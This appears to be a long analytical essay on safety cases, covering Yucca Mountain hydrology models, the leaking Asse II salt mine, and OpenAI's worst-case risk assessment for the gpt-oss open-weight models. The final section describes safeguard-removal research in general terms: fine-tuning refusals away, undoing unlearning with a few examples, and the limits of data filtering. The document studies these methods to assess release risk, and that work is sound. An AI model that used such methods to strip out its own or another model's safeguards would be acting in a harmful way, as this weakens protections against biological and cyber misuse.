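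Tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that weapons tests also released, is evidence that some fast paths exist. USGS and Los Alamos both found signs of modern water in the tunnels, but they disagreed about how many places had it because they set different thresholds. The Nevada researchers also collected water seeping into the south end of the tunnel. They thought it had arrived quickly, but it carried little bomb chlorine, perhaps because earlier water had washed the chlorine out of the path. Low chlorine ratios are therefore not good evidence that water moves slowly.

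The episode fits the argument by Oreskes and colleagues that data depend on assumptions, since even a measured ratio required a theory about what soaking does to rock. The change to a model with fracture flow also had support from evidence other than chlorine-36, so it would still be justified if contamination turned out to explain the Los Alamos results.

### Titanium shields and a larger model

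With more water expected in the tunnels, DOE changed its design after the 1998 assessment. It made the outer shell of the waste package from a corrosion-resistant nickel alloy and added titanium drip shields over the packages to keep off water and falling rock. The site had originally been attractive because it was dry, but the safety case now relied heavily on how slowly these two metals corrode.

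Engineers can test the metal barriers more easily than the mountain. The nickel alloy shell was to be about 20 millimetres thick. If it loses 10 nanometres a year, a rate of the order found in tests lasting about five years, it will last two million years. But that calculation extrapolates the tests by a factor of 400,000 and assumes that the metal corrodes evenly, not in pits or crevices. As with copper at Forsmark, a small chemical effect that a short test misses could determine how long the shell lasts. The drip shields also depended on future workers, because DOE planned to install them only shortly before closure, perhaps a century after the first waste arrived.

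The total-system model, which combined all these processes into one calculation of dose, grew with each assessment. DOE published versions in the early 1990s, 1995, 1998, 2000 and 2008, the last with its licence application. The 2008 version had nearly 400 uncertain inputs, and its average dose peaked at about 0.002 mSv a year in the first 10,000 years, against a limit of 0.15 mSv, and about 0.02 mSv a year in the first million years, against a limit of 1 mSv.

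Adding processes makes a model look more like the site, but each one brings assumptions that need testing. Running the model hundreds of times with different inputs doesn't test those assumptions, because every run uses the same conceptual model. If DOE had run its model this way in 1990 with infiltration rates between 0.01 and 0.5 millimetres a year, the range of results would have looked wide but still excluded the later estimates.

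DOE's choice of infiltration estimate shows how value judgements enter the assessment. After e-mails in 2005 suggested that some USGS staff had falsified quality records, DOE had Sandia National Laboratories build a new model, whose estimates were about three times higher than those of USGS. The Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board, a federal body that reviews DOE's scientific work, preferred the USGS estimates because they used more data from the site and agreed with several independent kinds of evidence. DOE kept the Sandia model for its application. That choice might be right if the assessment is meant to be cautious, but the USGS estimates are the better choice if it is meant to help people understand the mountain, and hydrology alone cannot settle which purpose the assessment has.

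### Bounding the outcome

Defenders of performance assessment reply that a reliable overestimate is enough, and EPA accepted this reasoning for spalling at WIPP. This answers much of the philosophical objection, because a false model can still give a safe upper bound. It also explains why DOE could accept an infiltration estimate that the review board thought too high.

The reply fails if a surprise shows that the true value lies outside the bound. In 1990, 0.5 millimetres a year was the pessimistic end of the range, but eight years later it was far below the average. Rainfall gives a safer bound, since no more water can soak into the mountain than falls on it or runs onto it. That bound needs no theory of fractures, but at 170 millimetres a year it is so loose that a repository assessed with it might not comply. It also limits only the total, and fractures can concentrate water from a wide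 area onto a few packages. Bounds tight enough to be useful usually depend on a conceptual model, so Bredehoeft's objection still applies.

### Predictions in underground laboratories

Scientists can also test a model by using it to predict the result of an experiment before anyone does it. This guards against forced adequacy, because nobody can adjust the model to data that do not yet exist. *Hydrology of Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (Flint, Flint and colleagues, 2001) reports that hydrologists used their flow model to predict what new boreholes and tunnels at the site would show. Flint and colleagues thought that working back and forth between models and measurements increased confidence in both the conceptual and numerical models.

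Such tests can reveal processes that a model leaves out. In the Stripa mine in Sweden, researchers measured the water entering a group of parallel boreholes and then excavated a tunnel where the boreholes had been. Much less water entered the tunnel, probably because the excavation had altered the rock around it. A model calibrated only on the boreholes would not have predicted the drop, which the experiment revealed within a few years.

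Blind prediction tests cover only short periods. DOE heated a section of rock at Yucca Mountain for four years, and 10,000 years is 2,500 times as long. A successful prediction is good evidence about heat and water in the first years after burial, but little evidence about slow corrosion, a wetter climate or undrilled rock. Blind prediction therefore addresses the complaint that modellers fit their models to the data, but not the objection to extrapolating so far.

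Using models to decide what to study, which Oreskes and colleagues considered the best use of models, can also mislead researchers. Ewing and Grambow complain that decades of research on spent fuel and waste glass have had little influence on safety cases, and that there is a strong tendency to repeat old work without building on it. They attribute the lack of influence to the calculated dose, which hardly changes when the waste dissolves faster. If the model overrates another barrier, that result will wrongly make research on the waste seem unnecessary. A programme can reduce this risk by funding some research that its own model ranks as unimportant.

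### Fit for whose purpose?

The third reply is that a model only has to be good enough for a regulator to make a decision, not true. The hydrologist Ghislain de Marsily and his colleagues made this argument against Konikow and Bredehoeft in 1992. As Andréassian (2022) summarises it, validation exercises cannot ensure perfection but help hydrogeologists do their best by increasing their confidence in a model. De Marsily's group asked only for "engineering confidence". Oreskes and colleagues called this commendably honest, but expected the public to react very differently to a claim that a model was "verified".

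In a dialogue published in *Risk Analysis* in 1999, Ewing and Konikow debated the issue with Martin Tierney and Rob Rechard, who defended performance assessment. Ewing and Konikow accepted that an assessment helps to organise research, but they called the process essentially unscientific and thought that uncertainty about the conceptual models might limit confident use of the results to short periods. Tierney and Rechard agreed that it was unscientific, but only in the sense that engineering is, since it uses existing knowledge to inform a decision and does not try to discover new laws of nature. They argued that simple, scientifically acceptable models could give regulators useful and objective information.

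The defenders are right that engineers make good decisions with imperfect models, but repositories lack the record of past failures that engineers can usually use. Whether a model is "good enough" also depends on how large an error society will accept and who bears the consequences. Shrader-Frechette's objection therefore still holds, but it also applies to her own proposal, because monitored storage for a century depends on a judgement about future institutions that is no easier to test than a judgement about rock.

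The NRC was responsible for deciding whether to license Yucca Mountain. The government decided in 2009 to abandon the site, and DOE tried to withdraw its application in 2010. The NRC's licensing board refused to allow this, but the review stopped in 2011 for lack of money. In 2013 the D.C. Circuit ordered the NRC to resume work with the funds it had left. The NRC's staff published the volume of their evaluation covering the post-closure safety case in October 2014 and the remaining volumes by January 2015.

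The staff concluded that DOE's analysis met the requirements for safety after closure, including the dose limits and the rule on multiple barriers. They nevertheless advised against authorising construction, for two reasons unrelated to whether the model was right. DOE had not secured the necessary land and water rights, and a supplement to the environmental impact statement was unfinished.

The favourable finding is evidence that specialists outside DOE thought the model was adequate for the rule. It is weaker evidence than a licence would have been, because the NRC never ruled on the application. Its judges had admitted nearly 300 objections, most from Nevada, but never held the hearing on them. In Sweden, a court that heard SKB's opponents was less satisfied about the canister than the regulator was, so a hearing on Yucca Mountain might have changed the outcome.

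American spent fuel stayed at the surface. *Can Shale Safely Host U.S. Nuclear Waste?* (2013) reports about 70,000 tonnes of it in pools and dry casks at 75 sites. This arrangement resembles the storage Shrader-Frechette preferred, but it came about because the repository stalled, and most of the fuel remains at the power plants that produced it.

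## Waste buried at Asse II without a long-term safety case

Germany buried about 126,000 drums of radioactive waste in Asse II, a former salt mine in Lower Saxony, between 1967 and 1978, before anyone had shown that the mine would be safe in the long term. Groundwater has been running into the mine since 1988, and German law now requires the operator to remove the drums. The argument at Yucca Mountain, by contrast, was about whether to believe DOE's model.

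The waste is low- and intermediate-level material such as scrap metal, filters and laboratory rubbish, and is much less radioactive than spent fuel. BGE's *Projektleistungsbericht 2017* (2026), a progress report by the federal company that now runs the mine, gives the waste's volume as about 47,000 cubic metres, in 13 chambers between 511 and 750 metres down. The 1,293 drums of intermediate-level waste in the highest chamber are about 1 per cent of the total, but they contained about 60 per cent of the declared radioactivity when they arrived.

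### A research mine in name

Miners dug potash and later rock salt at Asse II until 1964. The federal government then bought the mine, and a state research centre, later called Helmholtz Zentrum München (HMGU), ran it, officially to study how to store waste in salt. According to Business Panorama's *Atommüllbergung aus Asse*, BGE considers the mine to have been, in effect, a repository from 1971. BGE reports that an inquiry by Lower Saxony's parliament also rejected the research label in 2012.

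Researchers can justify an experiment by what they learn from it, and they can end it if it goes badly. At Asse, nobody planned to retrieve the drums. Workers at first stacked them in rows, but later tipped many of them down a slope of loose salt and covered them with more salt. Tipping was quicker and exposed the workers to less radiation, but it damaged some drums. The drums only had to survive the journey to the mine, and the salt was the only long-term barrier.

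Flooding was an obvious danger. Two other mines in the same ridge, Asse I and Asse III, had flooded by the mid-1920s, and Asse II had leaked too. According to a Bundestag document, expert reports from 1963 to 1965 recommended putting the waste in the lower parts of the mine and argued that, if the mine did flood, the brine would effectively shield the waste from surface water.

The argument has some basis in physics, because brine is heavier than fresh water and cannot dissolve more rock salt once it is saturated with it, so it may stay at the bottom of a mine for a long time. But salt creeps, which shrinks the rooms and squeezes the brine out, and gas from corroding metal pushes out more. Brine saturated with rock salt can also dissolve potash minerals, and Asse II contains a potash seam.

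These reports were hardly independent. According to the Bundestag document, they came from employees of the federal soil research institute, whose scientists had been early supporters of storing nuclear waste at Asse. The government relied on the reports when it began negotiating to buy the mine.

### Moving rock and shifting brine

At WIPP, DOE relies on creeping salt to close around the waste. The salt at Asse II also creeps, but it forms a narrow ridge full of large old chambers. Slides from BGE (2025) show that miners had dug to within a few metres of the surrounding rock. As the salt creeps into the empty chambers, the surrounding rock moves after it and cracks, which can let in water. The overlying rock has moved about 15 centimetres a year.

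BGE lowered a camera into the intermediate-level waste chamber in November 2025. The slab of salt above the chamber is about 4.6 metres thick, and cracks run through the lowest metre. Radar showed many more cracks than in 2016, and pieces of the ceiling had fallen. A laser scan measured the chamber's volume at about 9,150 cubic metres, nearly a third more than the 7,000 BGE had assumed.

The amount of brine flowing into the mine has changed less than its route. The inflow was 11.8 cubic metres a day in 2008, and BGE gives a long-term average of about 12.8, roughly the flow from a kitchen tap. From 1996, miners caught most of the brine on a plastic liner 658 metres down, above the main waste level. According to BGE's *On the trail of salt water* (2026), the liner dried up in early 2024, and more brine appeared at 725 metres a few weeks later. On the way down, the brine dissolved potash minerals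 and picked up mercury from the material used to fill old rooms, so one disposal company could no longer accept it.

In March 2026 miners found the fissure that supplies the brine and began collecting about 12.5 cubic metres a day there, using a system that BGE's *Asse II mine* (2026) describes as provisional. BGE has sent almost 40,000 cubic metres of brine off site since 2017, nearly the volume of the waste.

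The present flow is manageable, but BGE says it cannot rule out a sudden increase that the pumps could not handle. It has looked for ways to dispose of up to 500 cubic metres of brine a day in an emergency, but every company it asked to put the brine in mines, underground stores or deep boreholes refused. A mine that needs daily pumping also fails the basic requirement that a closed repository's safety must not depend on maintenance.

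### Disclosure and the retrieval law

In 2007, forty years after the first drums arrived, HMGU submitted a plan for closing the mine. The plan included no demonstration of long-term safety, according to a timeline from BGE. The timeline also records that between 2005 and 2008, HMGU pumped 74 cubic metres of contaminated brine from outside one of the waste chambers to a level 975 metres down, without the permit it needed for handling radioactive material.

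The public learned about the contaminated brine in summer 2008. *ASSE II* (SPD-Fraktion im Niedersächsischen Landtag, 2008), a motion by the Social Democrats in the state parliament, dates the first reports to June. That September, federal and state ministers agreed to replace HMGU, and the Federal Office for Radiation Protection took over on 1 January 2009. The mine, which HMGU had been closing under mining law, also came under nuclear law. BGE became the operator in 2017.

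Die Linke (2017), a left-wing party that had campaigned on the issue, claims that specialists had known about the mine's condition for some time, and that the authorities ignored warnings and discredited critical scientists. The party had an interest in making the scandal look large, but there is at least one clear example of a dismissed warning. In 1979, a working group led by Hans-Helge Jürgens warned that the southern side of the mine could lose its strength and the mine could flood. The mine's manager called the report unscientific. Water began to enter from the southern side in 1988.

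After comparing the options, the radiation protection office and the federal environment ministry decided to retrieve the waste if feasible, according to the Niedersächsischer Landtag's *Asse-Stilllegung durch Rückholung vorantreiben!*. In 2013 the Bundestag put retrieval into law. Under Section 57b of the Atomic Energy Act, the mine must now close without delay, and the waste should come out first. The operator must stop retrieval if it becomes unacceptably dangerous for workers or the public.

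### Why the drums are hard to remove

Nobody has retrieved waste from a mine like this before. The old tunnels beside the chambers are too damaged to use, so BGE needs a new shaft, Asse 5, and new tunnels to reach the waste from outside the old mine. BGE had expected to dig these tunnels through a uniform body of rock salt, but had to revise that assumption fundamentally after exploratory drilling.

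The waste is also difficult to handle. At the top of the heap of intermediate-level drums, the dose rate is about 167 mSv an hour. A worker there would reach the usual annual limit of 20 mSv in about seven minutes, so BGE is developing remotely operated machines and testing several kinds of drum gripper. Most of the drums in that chamber are intact, but some are dented or have loose lid clamps. Elsewhere in the mine, machines will have to dig drums out of salt that has pressed on them for half a century.

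Even looking into a chamber takes years. Filters at the intermediate-level chamber first showed raised radiation in 2015, the state ministry approved an inspection in 2022, and BGE carried it out in 2025. BGE started drilling towards chamber 12 on the 750-metre level in May 2023. It did not see the drums inside until August 2025, through a hole the size of a tennis ball (BGE, *After around 50 years*, 2025).

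BGE also has to keep the old mine from collapsing or flooding while it prepares to retrieve the waste. Between 2017 and 2026, it pumped about 142,000 cubic metres of a special concrete into the mine, three times the volume of the waste. This work competes with retrieval for space and staff, and both compete with the search for the brine. Once the drums are at the surface, BGE will have to treat and store them, because Germany has no repository ready to take them.

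### A start date that keeps moving

In 2020, BGE planned to start retrieval in 2033. It submitted its first licence application, for the new shaft and tunnels (BGE, 2025), on 30 June 2025. In March 2026 a spokeswoman conceded that retrieval would not start in 2033. According to SAT.1 Regional's *Marodes Atommülllager Asse* (2026), BGE said that the 2020 plan had used rough time estimates, some of them much too low.

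BGE now expects to start clearing the site for the shaft in 2031 and to have its hoist working in 2039, according to its *Construction of Asse 5 shaft pushes back retrieval* (April 2026). It can't begin digging the tunnels that lead to the waste until then, so retrieval will be delayed by at least six years, and BGE gives no new start date. It intends to apply in 2027 for permission to retrieve the intermediate-level waste first.

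The estimated cost has also risen. The 2020 plan put the cost up to the start of retrieval at more than €3 billion, according to finanzen.at's *Geplante Atommüll-Bergung aus der Asse um Jahre verschoben* (2026). Business Panorama reports that preparation alone is now expected to cost about €4.7 billion, or some €37,000 per drum. BGE says it cannot yet predict the total.

### The case for sealing the mine

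The alternative is to leave the drums where they are, fill the remaining rooms and flood the mine with a magnesium chloride solution that hardly dissolves the salts around it. HMGU's closure plan also relied on such a solution. BGE does not propose this option, but it has to prepare similar measures in case the inflow gets out of control. It has calculated the highest dose that people near the mine would receive after such an emergency.

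| Results presented | Emergency measures | Highest dose per year | Years until the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | complete | 8 µSv | about 6,600 |
| April 2026 | complete | 20 µSv | about 2,500 |
| April 2026 | partly complete | 450 µSv | about 800 |

These figures support sealing more than one might expect. A dose of 20 µSv a year is about 1 per cent or less of natural background radiation, and a fifteenth of the IAEA's limit for repositories. Retrieval would expose workers now to spare people thousands of years from now a small dose. It would also keep the mine open for decades. If the mine flooded during that time, before the emergency measures were finished, the calculated dose would be more than 20 times higher, at one and a half times the IAEA limit.

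But the calculations are a weak basis for an irreversible decision. BGE calls them orienting calculations and says they contain several pessimistic assumptions, so the real doses may be lower. Their results also changed a great deal within a year. In 2025 the intermediate-level chamber seemed to cause most of the dose, but in 2026 nearly all the waste areas contributed about equally when the measures were complete. If the newer result is right, removing only the intermediate-level drums would do little for long-term safety, even though they contained most of the radioactivity.

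The 450 µSv figure assumes that BGE has sealed the shafts and supplied all the flooding solution, so it is not a worst case. Flooding could require up to 1.2 million cubic metres of solution, and BGE does not expect to have that much in storage for about nine years. Its interim supplier could deliver 800 to 1,300 cubic metres a day, so the full amount would take two and a half to four years to arrive.

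Lower Saxony's environment minister, Christian Meyer, accuses BGE of preparing to flood the mine instead of clearing it. BGE answers that the precautionary measures have to be in place before retrieval starts. The measures are useful whether the mine is flooded or cleared, so repeated delays to retrieval could leave it sealed without anyone having decided to seal it.

### Would a safety case have stopped the project?

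NEI Magazine's *Germany probes Asse II waste* says that disposal as practised at Asse could not get a licence under today's law. A modern regulator would expect the operator to explain, before burying any waste, how it would stay isolated after pumping ends. The Finnish regulator held up Posiva's licence for more than two years over such questions.

German experience also suggests that such a demand can change what operators do. Parliament tightened the law in 1976 to require a full licensing procedure for repositories, and burial at Asse stopped when the existing permits expired at the end of 1978. HMGU's flooding plan also did not go ahead after the authorities insisted on a demonstration of long-term safety. By then, however, the waste was already in the mine, and rejecting a bad closure plan could not improve the site.

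It is less clear that a safety case written in the 1960s would have kept the waste out. The government's experts had considered flooding, the event that matters most, and concluded that it would be harmless. They could have reached the same conclusion in a safety case. The international dose limit for the public was then 5 mSv a year, so even a calculated dose of 450 µSv would have been less than a tenth of the limit. BGE's figure depends on barriers that nobody had planned in 1967. Without them, the mine might have performed much worse, but assessors at the time had no good way to calculate that.

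Asse is also a single case, and there is no similar mine to compare it with where Germany required a safety case and then buried the waste. It shows how expensive it can be to look for a long-term safety argument after burial, but not how often looking for one first would prevent a failure. At WIPP, a drum burst because of a packing error even though the repository had a certified safety case.

Stefan Wenzel, Lower Saxony's environment minister in 2016, argued instead in Strahlentelex's *Rückholbarkeit und Möglichkeit zur Fehlerkorrektur gewährleisten* (2016) that waste should stay retrievable so that later generations can correct mistakes. Stronger drums in accessible rows would have made retrieval easier now, but they would not have kept the water out, and BGE would still need a new shaft to reach them. Independent reviewers in 1965 might have done more good if they had asked why anyone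 expected a mine between two flooded ones to stay dry.

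## The safety argument for OpenAI's gpt-oss release

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of two language models called gpt-oss. Unlike the operators of Asse II, it had first written down why it thought an irreversible step was safe enough. OpenAI does not compare its argument with a repository's, but both have to justify safety in advance, because the company could not monitor, correct or withdraw the models after release.

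OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports the results, and *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the main experiment. Developers of earlier open models had usually measured how often the released version refused dangerous requests. Wallace and colleagues thought this tested the wrong version, because anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. OpenAI therefore removed the refusals itself, trained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to be as capable as possible in biology and cyber security, and measured what it could do.

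OpenAI concluded that even the altered model stayed below the level at which the company considers a model dangerous, and that it added little to what people could already do with other open models. Only the second conclusion depends on what else was available when gpt-oss was released.

### The assumed attacker

OpenAI's danger levels come from its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. A model reaches "High" in biology if it gives novices meaningful help that enables them to create known biological threats. The policy also covers cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI left self-improvement out of the experiment because it thought gpt-oss was far below High in that area and that some extra training would not change this.

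Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical skill, access to specialised data, and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, who could not have built a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI simulated this attacker using its own best training methods. The assumed budget is generous. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, so at an illustrative $2 an hour, a million dollars would buy about a quarter of that computing. An attacker at the top of the seven-figure range could have paid for all of it, and would have lacked only the expertise to train such a model.

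The extra training nearly eliminated refusals of unsafe requests without reducing the model's general ability. Refusals therefore gave practically no protection against an attacker who could do this training, and the safety argument had to rest on what the model could not do.

### Biology

OpenAI could not directly measure whether a novice could make a biological weapon with the model's help. Instead, it gave the model written tests of skills the novice would need and compared its scores with those of human experts. The results below are for the altered model.

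| Test | Expert score | Altered gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Long questions on creating biological threats | about 20% | above |
| Virology troubleshooting | 40% (average) | above |
| Hands-on knowledge that is rarely written down | 63% (80th percentile), 80% (consensus) | between the two |
| ProtocolQA: finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 42% (median), 54% (higher benchmark) | below both |
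| TroubleshootingBench: finding errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% (80th percentile) | below |

OpenAI also compared the model with o3, a closed model that it had judged to be below High. In the experiment by Wallace and colleagues, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on hands-on knowledge and scored lower on the other tests. In the model card, o3 is ahead on hands-on knowledge too. The results probably differ because the experiment used a version of gpt-oss from shortly before release. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, ran four more tests, and the altered model performed about as well as o3 on average.

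The altered model matched or beat many experts on written tests of knowledge, and its main weakness was working out why a laboratory procedure had failed. The first claim therefore depends heavily on two tests of troubleshooting. One outside reviewer wanted OpenAI to drop ProtocolQA from its criteria because the test covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, saying no other test gave the same safety signal.

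These two tests are also small. ProtocolQA has 108 questions, and OpenAI compared models with experts on 52 questions from TroubleshootingBench. If a model answers 30 per cent of 52 questions correctly, the statistical uncertainty is about 12 percentage points either way, so its true accuracy could be above or well below the experts' 36.4 per cent. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their results are noisy and may not show everything the model could do.

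Two days after gpt-oss, OpenAI released GPT-5, a stronger model that runs only on servers under its control. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in biology as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. It could add safeguards to GPT-5 and still sell access, whereas treating gpt-oss as High would probably have meant keeping the weights back. The difference in treatment may still be right, since gpt-oss was the weaker model. But releasing gpt-oss required a more confident judgement than releasing GPT-5 did, and the tests supporting that judgement were no better.

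### Cyber security

OpenAI tested the model's cyber security skills with puzzles from hacking competitions and five simulated computer networks. It counted a task as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 12 attempts. This favours the attacker, since a model with a 5 per cent chance of solving a task on each attempt has a 46 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 12.

The altered model scored three percentage points below o3 on professional-level puzzles. Neither it nor any other model completed a whole attack on the simulated networks without help. Specialised training hardly improved the scores. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75 per cent of them. They thought that many attempts might be practical for someone searching public code for weaknesses, but would deter an attacker who had to stay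 unnoticed on a live system.

The model failed mostly because it managed its time badly, misused tools and abandoned promising approaches too early. This is good evidence that an attacker could not easily turn gpt-oss into a much better hacker. It is less reassuring about later models, because developers work hard to remove these weaknesses for commercial reasons, and a model that manages long tasks better will probably also be better at attacks.

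### What the outside reviewers could check

Before the release, OpenAI asked SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR (a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities) to review its method. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 the reviewers had marked urgent.

METR (2025) made 17 of the recommendations. OpenAI counts nine of these as adopted, while METR's table lists eight, plus an urgent one that OpenAI only partly addressed. The review improved the experiment. OpenAI corrected a version of ProtocolQA that had overstated scores, retested all the models on it, and strengthened its simulated attack in the area where the model had been weakest.

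OpenAI only partly addressed one recommendation, which was to give clear criteria for calling a model High. It first described a holistic judgement based on scores, threat models and safeguards. When METR raised the issue again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but it did not share them or explain how it had chosen them. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the published scores support OpenAI's verdict. STUK had a similar problem with Posiva, whose performance targets mostly lacked measurable criteria, but STUK could withhold approval until Posiva answered.

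OpenAI's own Safety Advisory Group decided that gpt-oss was below the High capability threshold. OpenAI did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea, and would only consider recommendations that it could carry out in 14 working days. METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval. METR removed one reference to an unpublished draft at OpenAI's request, but states that its conclusions did not change.

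The review also did not cover attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, or people who make the model more dangerous by accident. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own work and then publishes the result. People who could not have done the retraining themselves could then download a more dangerous model.

### Marginal risk

The second claim is about marginal risk, or how much a release adds to the existing danger. OpenAI compared the altered gpt-oss with three Chinese open models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. On most of the biology tests, at least one of them came close to the altered gpt-oss. On TroubleshootingBench, however, gpt-oss was clearly better both before and after the extra training. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to biological capability without significantly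 advancing the frontier.

The comparison was pessimistic about gpt-oss because OpenAI did not put the other three models through the same training, and in most of the tests only gpt-oss could search the web. The other models' worst-case abilities were therefore probably greater than their scores indicated, which would mean that gpt-oss made less difference than it appeared to.

The argument is sound in one respect: if an equally capable model is already on thousands of computers, withholding another one protects hardly anybody. But the result depends on when the comparison is made. OpenAI at first used mainly DeepSeek R1-0528 as its baseline, and SecureBio found that the altered gpt-oss generally outperformed it. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out during the review, and OpenAI then relied on them to show that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the state of the art. Their release made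 that claim easier to defend but did not make gpt-oss any safer.

Once OpenAI had published gpt-oss, it became part of the baseline for the next developer. Suppose that the best open model scores B on some test, that a score of T would be dangerous, and that each release may add at most s without counting as a significant advance. Open models can then reach the dangerous score after

(T − B) ÷ s

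releases. With B at 30 per cent, T at 54 per cent and s at 4 points, this takes six releases, and every one of them passes the test of marginal risk. Wallace and colleagues warn of this themselves, and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well so that a series of small steps does not reach High or worse.

Assessing releases by marginal risk also leaves some harm that no developer has to count. Suppose a release raises the yearly chance of a serious attack by 0.1 percentage points, and a rival would have published an equal model six months later. The first developer can argue that its release adds only six months of extra risk. When the rival publishes, its model adds no marginal risk because the capability is already available. Together, the two developers account for six months of extra risk, although the risk lasts as long as people can use the models.

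Other companies' releases do not weaken the first claim, because they do not make gpt-oss any more capable. Its weakness is that OpenAI tested the model with the tools and training methods of 2025, and the weights will still be available when better tools exist. The model card describes the model's cyber security scores as probable lower bounds, because better software around the model could raise them substantially.

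### Removing knowledge before training

A developer could make an attacker's task harder by ensuring the model never learns the dangerous material. This is one way to achieve tamper resistance, in which a safeguard survives attempts to remove it by further training.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested the idea in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, filtering text related to biological threats out of the training data for some of them. They then trained the filtered models on such text to try to restore the missing knowledge. The models remained resistant after 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens (fragments of words), whereas safeguards added to finished models had rarely lasted more than a few dozen steps. The filtering did not measurably reduce unrelated abilities.

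This is strong evidence that missing knowledge is harder to restore than a refusal is to remove. But the attack that the models withstood was cheap. The computing needed to train a model is roughly

6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

which here comes to about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations. A modern chip doing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second needs about nine hours for this, or less than $20 at the earlier price of $2 an hour. An attacker would also have to collect the text, which may be the harder part. Even so, the experiment says little about the attacker that OpenAI assumed, who could spend more than 50,000 times as much on computing.

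The filtered models could also still use dangerous information supplied to them, for example through a search tool. OpenAI's experiment suggests that this matters a great deal, because most of the improvement in biology came from the loss of refusals and from web browsing, and filtering the training data prevents neither.

OpenAI also filtered some of gpt-oss's training data. It removed harmful text, particularly on biosecurity, and roughly halved the data it took from several biological collections. To see whether the halving helped, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that OpenAI had trained without the halving. The two did about equally well in biology. This does not contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because halving a collection leaves most of its facts in place. If ten documents contain the same fact and each has an even chance of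 removal, the chance that all ten are removed is about one in a thousand.

Later evidence comes mainly from models trained on genetic sequences instead of ordinary text. The developers of one such model, Evo 2, left the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and fungi out of its training data. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that such filtering slows or deters attackers but does not stop them, because they can train an open model on the missing data if it is public. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* found that filtered biological models still contained, or could recover, some of the knowledge their developers had tried to withhold. These results weaken the case for filtering language models but do not refute it, because genetic data is unusually easy to find in public databases.

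Other safeguards look less durable. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) summarises research on "unlearning", which tries to delete knowledge from a finished model. Unlearning has tended to hide the knowledge instead, and researchers have undone leading methods by training a model on as few as ten unrelated examples. Newer methods try to confine selected abilities to separate parts of a model, which the developer can leave out of the release, but researchers have shown this only in small models. Tse and colleagues consider filtering one of the most durable defences available but advise developers not to rely on it alone.

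### Open models in late 2026

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) cites a 2025 estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year. The gap varies with the task. In December 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open model that scored higher than GPT-5 on many tests of reasoning.

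Even a constant gap is a problem for the first claim, because closed models keep improving. In April 2026, SecureBio tested two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the filters for biological content switched off. The model exceeded all the expert scores on SecureBio's tests of biological knowledge. It also did well on longer practical tasks, though that evidence was less conclusive. If open models follow after six months to a year, one of them will reach this level between October 2026 and April 2027. Its developer could not then argue, as OpenAI did, that the model falls short of experts on the tests that matter most.

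The developer would instead have to show that high scores do not mean the model would really help an attacker, which is much harder. Zhang quotes the AI researcher David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that existing tests can show a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". That month, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that its Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Because that model is closed, Anthropic could at least go on monitoring how people used it.

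Some developers of open models have begun to release them in stages. Z.AI, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models, released GLM-5.3 this way in August 2026, citing dual-use risks. It first let selected security partners test the model under controlled conditions, then offered wider access through its own servers, and published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations. This account comes from Tse and colleagues, whose framework Z.AI helped to write, and they give no scores for the model or criteria for passing. Releasing in stages lets the company stop if the partners find something alarming, but once the weights are published, GLM-5.3 can't be recalled any more than gpt-oss can.

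### Frameworks proposed in 2026

In a master's project at Tsinghua University, Zhang proposes that developers describe the attackers they have in mind before running any tests. The description would cover technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Zhang compares this to the plans that medical researchers register before a trial, which make it harder to choose the question after seeing the results. OpenAI described its attacker's skills and budget but did not specify how long the attacker could keep trying, which matters a great deal for weights that remain available indefinitely.

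The framework by Tse and colleagues is broader. Z.AI developed it with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers treat an open model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one, because more people can alter it and nobody controls where it runs. They also recommend that developers test what a well-resourced attacker could turn the model into, as OpenAI did, measure marginal risk, and repeat the affected tests whenever the training data, methods or tools change materially.

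Tse and colleagues describe four kinds of attacker, from ordinary users who rely on ready-made tools to organisations with resources comparable to a developer's. They stress that a skilled team can remove the safeguards once and publish the altered model for everyone else. The chance that an average user could remove them is therefore a poor measure of risk. If 1,000 groups can remove the safeguards and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of publishing an altered model, at least one almost certainly will.

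The framework sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. A developer may release a green model in full, must restrict or stage the release of a yellow one, and must withhold a red one. The developer places a model by weighing its capability, possible attackers and likely uses against society's ability to withstand harm. The same model could therefore be acceptable in a country that screens orders for synthetic DNA but not in one that doesn't. This is reasonable in principle, but weights cross borders easily, and a country can stop screening after the release.

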